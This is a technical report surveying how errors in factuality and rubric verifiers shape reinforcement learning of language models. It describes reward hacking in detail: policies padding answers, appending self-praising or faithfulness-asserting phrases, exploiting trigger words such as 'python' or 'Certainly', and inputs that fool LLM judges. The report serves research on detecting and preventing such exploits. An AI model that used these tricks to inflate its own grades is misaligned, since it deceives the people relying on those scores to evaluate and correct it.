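Any fact that passes D-FActScore also passes FActScore. So out of every 100 facts from Llama, 21.6 failed D-FActScore and 16.4 of those passed FActScore, which implies a false-accept rate of about 76%. People made these judgments, so the errors come from FActScore's rule of accepting support from any page, and a better verifier model would not remove them. The rate should be much lower on ordinary prompts, because these names were chosen to be ambiguous.

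The automatic version is a weaker remedy. For Llama, it measured a gap of 8.9 points between the two metrics, about half the 16.4 points that human evaluators found. It also needs an evidence source that keeps information about different people separate, as Wikipedia does and web search results often do not.

### Partial evidence and related events

Suppose an answer includes the claim that a mill closed in 1911 after a fire. A passage that records the closure but not the fire supports part of the claim, and a passage about a different fire at the same mill is related to it only by topic. A weak verifier may accept either passage as proof of the whole claim.

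The largest count of such errors comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases in which the training verifier judged that an answer met a criterion and three outside judges all disagreed. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 21.1%, the answer matched the criterion's general topic without making the required point, and in roughly 8% the verifier accepted a related but different concept. In most of the rest, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.

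These percentages are shares of all the errors, not error rates. A rubric verifier checks whether an answer contains required content, whereas a factuality verifier checks whether the evidence supports a statement. Both compare a statement with a text, so the same mistakes are likely in a factuality reward, but their proportions may differ.

Splitting the sentence about the mill into two claims would prevent a partial match. But as with the sentence about Chuck Norris, it would lose the link between the two facts, which may be the false part.

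### True claims in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that targets this weakness. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each, shuffled the list, and had the model retell the events as if they had happened in the new order. In the paper's example, a man is violent toward a woman, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

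AUC measured how well each evaluator separated accurate summaries from altered ones. It is the probability that an accurate text scores higher than an altered one, so chance is 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, so it could not tell the two apart. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, reached 56.6%, and GPT-4o-mini, given the entire text, reached 64.2%. FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so splitting the text into claims lowered its score by almost 14 points here.

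Their remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks both. It multiplies the share of claims that are correct events by the fraction of event pairs in the right order, then adds the share that are correct descriptions. If an answer contains six events and four descriptions, all correct, but half the event pairs are reversed, DoveScore gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70, while factual precision is 1. DoveScore's AUC was 65.3%, clearly higher than that of the other claim-by-claim methods but only one point above that of GPT-4o-mini reading the text directly. On the most subtly altered texts, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini.

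Claims can also be related in ways other than order. Chiang and Lee give the example of a false statement that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and neither is an event, so DoveScore's order check would not catch the false "because". A policy gains nothing directly from such errors, since the correct version earns the same reward, but it also has no incentive to get sequence and cause right.

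### Phrases without factual content

Some verifiers also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score a summary against its source document. QuestEval generates and answers questions, SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of scoring. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini with a scoring prompt.

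For each metric, the researchers searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries for unusually common word pairs. The pairs included simple references to the source document. The researchers turned one of these into an incomplete phrase and also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with its source. They scored each of the two alone, in place of the summary, and again after appending it to the summary.

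The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries under SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending a phrase raised a summary's score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one example, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, MiniCheck's score for a statement that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed.

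An empty phrase contradicts nothing, so a metric may reasonably prefer it to a summary with errors, which may explain part of the effect. Metrics that average over sentences can also let added text dilute errors, as factual precision does. Appending a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised scores as much as correcting the summary. Neither explanation makes the metrics safer as rewards, and small checkers like MiniCheck are attractive for training because they take little compute to run.

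This test has been only partly repeated on newer verifiers. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven edits that preserve a summary's accuracy, such as paraphrasing and simplification, and scored the results with six metrics. A newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was mostly stable but had trouble with negations that left the meaning unchanged, especially in legal texts. They did not test empty phrases, so the newer model may still be vulnerable to them.

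Language models acting as judges can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a single symbol or a generic opening to a line of reasoning was enough to win approval. The average false-accept rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. They also describe a training reward that came from a model judging reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain disappeared. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the exploits in rubric training. A sentence declaring a summary faithful to its source is a mild form of self-praise.

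GPT-4o-mini's resistance to empty phrases is not enough to recommend it as a verifier, because noticing small errors is a different skill. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) introduced factual errors into correct answers in four increasing steps. In these 2025 experiments, metrics that split answers into claims tracked the increase in errors better than language models that judged the whole answer.

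The model also relies partly on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles with two summaries each. One summary matched the altered article, and the other was true but unsupported by the article. The model preferred the unsupported summary in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries when the articles were accurate. A verifier that does this could accept a popular misconception that the retrieved evidence does not support.

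### Training against a lenient verifier

To study how such errors affect training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training verifier marked as met. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive.

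Three outside judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but their verdicts were not used in the reward. Any gap between the two scores so came from differences in the verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were false accepts and 4.4% were false rejects. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects.

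Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the share of criteria the verifier had newly credited that all three judges rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under GPT-4o-mini again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

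The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting errors any faster, because it is the share of credits that are undeserved, and that share also rises when deserved credits fall. If one period brings 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones, the rate is 40%. If deserved credits later fall to 20 and undeserved ones stay at 40, the rate becomes 67%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, as a share of all criteria.

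Other results do show that the policy got worse. When it was trained with GPT-4o-mini, the medical reward kept rising while the panel's score peaked at 0.379 and then fell to 0.360. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

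The panel can also be wrong. When checked against expert labels on other answers, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the "undeserved" credits in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion helps less if they make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

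The proportions of each error type were nearly the same throughout training and for both verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other. Training seems to have made existing types of error more common without producing new types. This suggests that better checking of multi-part claims would help with more than one verifier.

### When the rubric is at fault

A policy can also genuinely satisfy a rubric and still give a worse answer. To separate this problem from wrong verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside models act as judges and compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

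On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness, probably because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

The comparison without rubrics was also slanted, because its prompt instructed the judges to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. That preference is sensible, but it favors the original model's shorter answers, so the size of the reversal depends partly on the prompt.

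The researchers also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting outside judges. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The method needs a rubric, so it does not directly apply to a factuality reward that has no list of expected content.

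### Weighting verdicts by their dependence on evidence

FARCA, Xie and colleagues' method for assigning credit to the words behind each claim, also gives less weight to verdicts that seem unreliable. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the verdict hardly changes, the verifier may have been relying on wording or prior knowledge.

The verifier gives each claim a score h between 0 and 1, which FARCA converts to r = 2h − 1, so that support is positive and contradiction is negative. If r′ is the score after the removal, the weight is

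w = sigmoid((|r − r′| − 0.16)/0.2)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The factual reward is the average of w × r over the claims in the model's reasoning. The same weight determines how far each verdict changes the update for the words that express the claim. The scores in this table are invented to show what the formula does.

| Claim | h before | h after | w | w × r |
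|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, supported by one sentence | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| False, supported by a sentence about a namesake | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| True, supported by several sentences | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| False, accepted because of its wording | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| True or invented, with no relevant evidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.25 |

As intended, the weighting reduces the reward for false claims that the verifier accepts because of their wording, but these claims still receive some reward because the weight never falls below 0.31. It doesn't help when the evidence is about a different person with the same name, because the verdict does depend on that evidence. It also lowers the reward for well-documented true claims, because other sentences still support them when one is removed. For claims without relevant evidence, the penalty drops from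 0.80 to 0.25, whether the claims are obscure truths or inventions.

In a pilot test with three verifiers, Xie and colleagues found that verdicts were more accurate when removing the key sentence changed the score more. They then trained two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on four hallucination benchmarks. On average, FARCA scored 1.75 points higher than the strongest competing factuality method on the Qwen model and 2.21 points higher on the Llama model.

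Most of that lead cannot be credited to the reliability weights with confidence. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.93 points, from 25.36 to 24.43, and the paper gives no error ranges. The tests used questions with short answers, and the factual reward applied to the reasoning before each answer. Whether the weights would stop a policy from exploiting false accepts in a long biography is still untested.

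## 2026: which verifier errors training exploits

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how accurate a verifier has to be, but their findings mostly concern different kinds of error. Some found that a policy learns almost as well when a fifth of its rewards are reversed. Others found that a verifier that makes few errors can still ruin a training run if the policy learns what triggers them.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

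In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a particular word.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of false claims. If it does so at random, rewording a false claim doesn't change its chance of passing, so the policy can't learn which false claims will pass. Now suppose the verifier accepts every false claim about an award and rejects all other false claims, and one in ten of the policy's false claims is about an award. The false-accept rate is still 10%, but answers with invented awards tend to outscore the rest of their group. The policy therefore learns to invent more awards, and the false-accept rate rises.

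Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for a group of answers, which pushes the policy in the wrong direction. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the signal from another 20%, leaving 60% on average. Without errors, training raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. The score stayed within 0.01 of 0.890 at every tested error rate up to 20% and was about 0.02 lower at 30%. There were only three to six runs per setting, so the figures at 20% are also consistent with a loss of almost 0.03.

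The researchers drew new errors each time the policy returned to a problem, so the verifier had no persistent errors. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, against 0.900 with real tests. These were single runs, and they don't show whether the smaller verifier led to a lower score because it made more errors or different ones.

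Some policies tolerate much less random error than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on a share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The average reward at the start of training can also mislead because it doesn't show whether better answers will get higher rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's rose as the attempts improved. At a setting where bluffing was rewarded slightly more than an honest attempt, all four runs with the checker recovered from an early fall and ended 68–85% honest, while all four with the lottery collapsed.

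### The case for a cheap verifier

The best evidence that training tolerates verifier errors comes from real verifiers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 language models as graders of medical answers and chose 12 to supply training rewards. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on PRBench, a set of finance and legal questions. The reward was a weighted score over rubric criteria, as in the Scale AI study. Three reference verifiers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained policies.

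The table gives results for seven of the twelve on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is the F1 score of the verifier's "criterion met" verdicts against those of the references. A dash means no completed run was available.

| Training verifier | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
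| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Most verifiers improved the policy substantially, but those with higher agreement often produced no greater improvement. The two Gemma models gave almost identical results, and Qwen3 Next 80B did about as well as GPT oss 20B for the largest policy. Across all three subjects, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best verifier on average and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading a thousand medical tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers chose it after seeing the training results, so it may do less well on a new task.

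The improvement was also less reliable when the test included easier questions. On that mixed set, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.29 before training, and training with seven of the eleven verifiers with completed runs lowered its score.

The clearest failure came when the smallest policy was trained with LFM2 24B as the verifier. Its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Qwen3 8B gives stronger evidence against choosing a verifier by agreement alone. It agreed with the references as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every policy trained with it ended below that policy's starting score. The researchers could not explain why.

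Answers also grew longer in every PRBench run. The average rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on finance questions to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. Because this happened with every verifier, the shared reward or training setup is a more likely cause than any one verifier's errors. The extra text may have been useful detail or padding. The references graded with the same rubrics, so they would also reward text that met more criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* states that its researchers ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, so its results are evidence about final scores, not about whether policies exploited their verifiers.

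The rubric-grading results probably overstate how much verifier error a factuality reward can tolerate. A rubric fixes what will be checked before the policy writes anything, so the policy can influence only the verdicts. Under a factuality reward, the policy's output also determines which claims are checked, so training can shift it toward the kinds of claims the verifier wrongly accepts. Rubric grading doesn't involve retrieval, so these runs give no information about errors caused by missing or misleading documents.

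### What happens when an error has a trigger

Egashira and colleagues added one error pattern at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which let them track the true score throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers per question. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly after training.

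| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

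The researchers describe three outcomes. One is a delay, in which the policy learned more slowly but ended near the normal score. Random errors and the format error both caused delays. A delay can still lower the final score when training time is fixed. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random.

Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50 the verifier accepted almost every answer, so the rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones. Rewarding "Certainly" also caused a plateau, because the policy started its answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly. Rewarding "Python" caused a collapse, because the policy wrote Python-like code and made up the output, and training reinforced that habit instead of arithmetic.

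To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain the pattern, compute each one's advantage using the true reward, and average the results. A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of them show how conditional advantage and initial frequency combine:

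| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer phrase disappeared harmlessly during training, but the more common one became dominant, and the policy ended up repeating its prompt.

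The verifier's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right number. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the policies did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the policy toward overestimating or underestimating. The outcome also depended on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python", so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

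Many real verifier errors may be just as hard for a policy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied wrong programs that a widely used set of code tests accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, accepting these programs inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on other problems, and the policy did not learn to produce more of them over 800 steps.

The "python" trigger makes hacking unusually easy because one word changes the reward from 0 to 1. In a factuality reward, one false claim that the verifier accepts raises the ten-claim answer's smoothed precision only from 0.545 to 0.583. Training should therefore push the policy less strongly toward any one trick, though the policy can repeat the trick with many claims.

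False rejects may do more harm in factuality training than they did in these experiments. One of the test verifiers rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector, so both avoided the error and learned the task. When a verifier rejects a true claim because the supporting document is missing, rewording doesn't help, so the policy can only drop the claim. Egashira and colleagues make the related point that if a verifier rejects all answers on a subject, the policy has nothing to learn from on that subject.

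They also tested using the perfect verifier on some steps as a partial remedy. When it was used once every ten steps, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For factuality, the closest equivalent would be a slower check with better evidence on a fraction of the training steps, but no check of open-ended claims is as reliable as checking arithmetic.

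### Measuring a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a way to identify dangerous verifiers in advance. They chose a task in which a program can compute the true quality of an explanation: explaining decisions made by access-control rules. These rules allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. The policy being trained receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. Because only 124,416 requests are possible, a program can try them all and find every smallest set of features that is enough to force the decision.

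The true score compares these sets with the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, and recall is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation covers. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers and scored prepared explanations with each. Some explanations were accurate, while others left out reasons, listed every feature or cited only irrelevant ones. The audit produces two numbers:

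- Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, the verifier prefers the worse one. A tie counts as half an error.
- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

A verifier can judge more claims correctly than another and still have a larger selection error. Suppose answer A has eight true claims out of ten and answer B has six. A verifier that rejects every false claim and half the true ones scores A at 0.40 and B at 0.30, so it ranks them correctly even though only 65% of its verdicts are right. A second verifier makes no mistakes on A but accepts three of B's four false claims, so 85% of its verdicts are right, but it scores A at 0.80 and B at 0.90. Training compares answers within a group, so the second verifier would push the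 policy toward the worse answer.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 before training. The table shows its true score after 150 steps with each verifier. Where it gives two figures, each is from a separate run.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalize irrelevant reasons | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
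| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
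| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited reasons | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to force the decision. Citing more features can't make them less sufficient, so the policy learned to pad. In the first run, the verifier's score on new requests ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run cites eight features when only three decide the outcome. The verifier scored it 1.00, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, for a true score of 0.55. The explanations did not get longer as they cited more features, so monitoring length would have missed the problem.

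The outcome-only verifier failed differently because almost every explanation stated the right decision. On 137 of 150 steps, all the answers in a group got the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that training exploits optimistic verifiers, while pessimistic ones only weaken the training signal. In this experiment, though, the noisy verifier harmed the policy about as much as the sufficiency verifier, which had a similar selection error. Optimistic verifiers look more harmful only after adjusting for how many training steps changed the policy, which makes their damage about 2.3 times as large. In practice, the noisy verifier's failure was easier to detect because its own score ended near 0.52, while the sufficiency verifier's scores were near perfect.

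The researchers expected the policy to exploit the language-model judge, which gave the starting policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Instead, the policy ended level with the average of the two exact-reward runs, 0.871. The audit had pointed to this result, because the judge rarely ranked explanations in the wrong order. But on average the judge scored the audit's prepared texts too low and the policy's own writing too high, so the sign of the gap can depend on which texts an auditor uses. The result comes from a single run with one judge.

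In the original experiment, the policy lost 0.218 when trained with the sufficiency verifier instead of exact rewards. The loss was smaller in ten runs on a second implementation, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The researchers tested whether differences in the number of trained parameters or in numerical precision explained the gap, and neither did. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preparatory training raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. They take this as evidence that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the verifier, but the two figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

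### What an audit of a claim verifier would measure

The ranking test should carry over to factuality better than the sign test. VeriScore is mostly pessimistic, yet training on it still produced padded answers. Binary RAR doesn't reward padding, but it is optimistic about invented details. A single average gap can't measure both faults. An audit of a factuality reward would need to compare whole answers and report selection error separately for each kind of exploit.

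One way to do this is to edit the policy's answers so that one version is clearly better. The table shows the selection error that smoothed precision would have on several such pairs even if every verdict were correct.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Adds ten true claims about another subject | 1 |
| Original | Adds ten paraphrases of one supported claim | 1 |
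| Deletes its false claims | Rewords them so that the extractor skips them | 0.5 |
| Gives events in the right order | Gives the same events in the wrong order | 0.5 |
| Includes a true claim about an obscure event | Replaces it with a namesake's achievement | 0 |
| Includes a true claim about an obscure event | Replaces it with an invented detail | 0 |

Running the same pairs through the real pipeline would measure how much selection error the verifier's mistakes add. If the search finds nothing about the obscure event but finds the namesake's achievement, the selection error for that pair rises from 0 to 1. If the verifier rejects both the obscure event and the invented detail, the two answers tie and the error is 0.5.

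Each kind of edit needs a fair number of pairs. If the true selection error is 0.20, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.04 with 100 independent pairs and about 0.02 with 400.

The auditor also has to decide which answer is better, and factuality has no exact score for this, as access control does. People would have to judge each answer's relevance and completeness, and check its truth with a wider search than the verifier uses. Some claims will stay unsettled, so the auditor could calculate selection error twice, counting those claims first as true and then as false, to see how much the result depends on them. Even an exact score can reward padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on real access rules, the padding policy had the highest average score, 0.779, because it cited almost every feature and so rarely missed a relevant one. The differences in overall score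 were within the margin of error, but reporting precision and recall separately would have revealed the padding.

Edited answers show whether a weakness exists, but not whether the policy will produce answers that exploit it. To assess that, the auditor would sample groups of answers from the starting policy and estimate each pattern's frequency and conditional advantage. Rare patterns are easy to miss. If a pattern appears in 1% of the policy's answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples, whereas a training run with four answers to each of 4,000 prompts would produce about 160. The grouped samples would also show how often all the answers in a group get equal scores, as they did under the outcome-only verifier.

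Such a check has a precedent in programming. Before training began, Zhang measured where a set of tests accepted wrong programs, then compared those measurements with what training rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where the errors would fall, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the errors.

An audit before training can go out of date as the policy's writing changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and searching for inputs that fool the verifier. The search has to continue after a repair. In one study they cite, retraining judges on the tokens known to fool them prevented all eight collapses seen earlier, but a new search found other tokens that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong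 answers.

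## October 2026: five factuality methods retested under one verifier

Most of the training results so far come from the teams that designed the rewards, and each team chose its own starting model, questions and metric. Amatya and colleagues made the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter starting model and scored the results with the same verifier. They could not fully reproduce any method, and none clearly outperformed the starting model on the shared tests.

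### The five methods

FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers. Before its DPO stage, FLAME fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers to factual questions, to avoid training it to state information it hasn't learned. FactAlign, a 2024 method by Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen, labels an answer desirable if its F1@100 under SAFE is above the model's average. It also labels each sentence.

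The other three methods use online reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains on short questions with known answers. Its reward gives credit for both correct answers and refusals, and also has terms for format and for the accuracy of the reasoning behind wrong answers.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates whether the model has the knowledge to answer a question. It samples several answers, measures how well they agree, and writes the resulting "knowledge state" into the prompt. The reward depends partly on that state. Finally, a second model uses the question, the knowledge state, the first answer and some retrieved passages to write a corrected answer.

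### Results in the original setups

The table compares published results with the retest. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method and measure | Published | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100 gain after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
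| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH without its last stage, mean precision gain | +1.20 | +0.33 |

The retest supported FLAME's advantage in factuality but not the claim that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the lower win rate. In both the published and the new figures, the DPO stage slightly lowered FLAME's biography score. FLAME's advantage came from the fine-tuning before DPO and from a smaller loss than standard DPO caused.

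FactAlign's released model showed the clearest sign of real improvement. Under SAFE, the average number of claims stayed near 46, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with a Wikipedia index.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign on a smaller model, without the general-purpose data used in the original, the score fell. Answers became shorter but denser, with 10.0 claims per hundred words instead of 7.7, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. F1@100 rewards this density whenever enough of the claims pass.

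Errors in released code also affected the rewards. KnowRL's published settings include a learning rate ten times the paper's, and both runs that used it collapsed into refusals. Its code dropped a marker at the start of the model's reasoning, which cut the facts available for scoring from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer and left two fifths of answers with none. Fixing this bug restored the reward signal but did not prevent the collapse.

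Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about such discrepancies. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study appeared. They supplied missing data for the method's last stage and confirmed that they had lost that stage's settings for Llama 3. The reply came too late for the runs, so the retest leaves out that stage, which accounts for most of FAITH's published gain of about ten points.

### One starting model, four tasks

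For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained only small adapters, which are weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. The long-form tasks were 495 biographies and 253 general factual requests, scored with VeriScore. A language model also labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, so the researchers could recalculate the scores without credit for irrelevant claims.

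In the table, "filtered" means after this relevance check. Precision is in percent, and the first five columns of figures are for biographies.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 | General precision | General filtered precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
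| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
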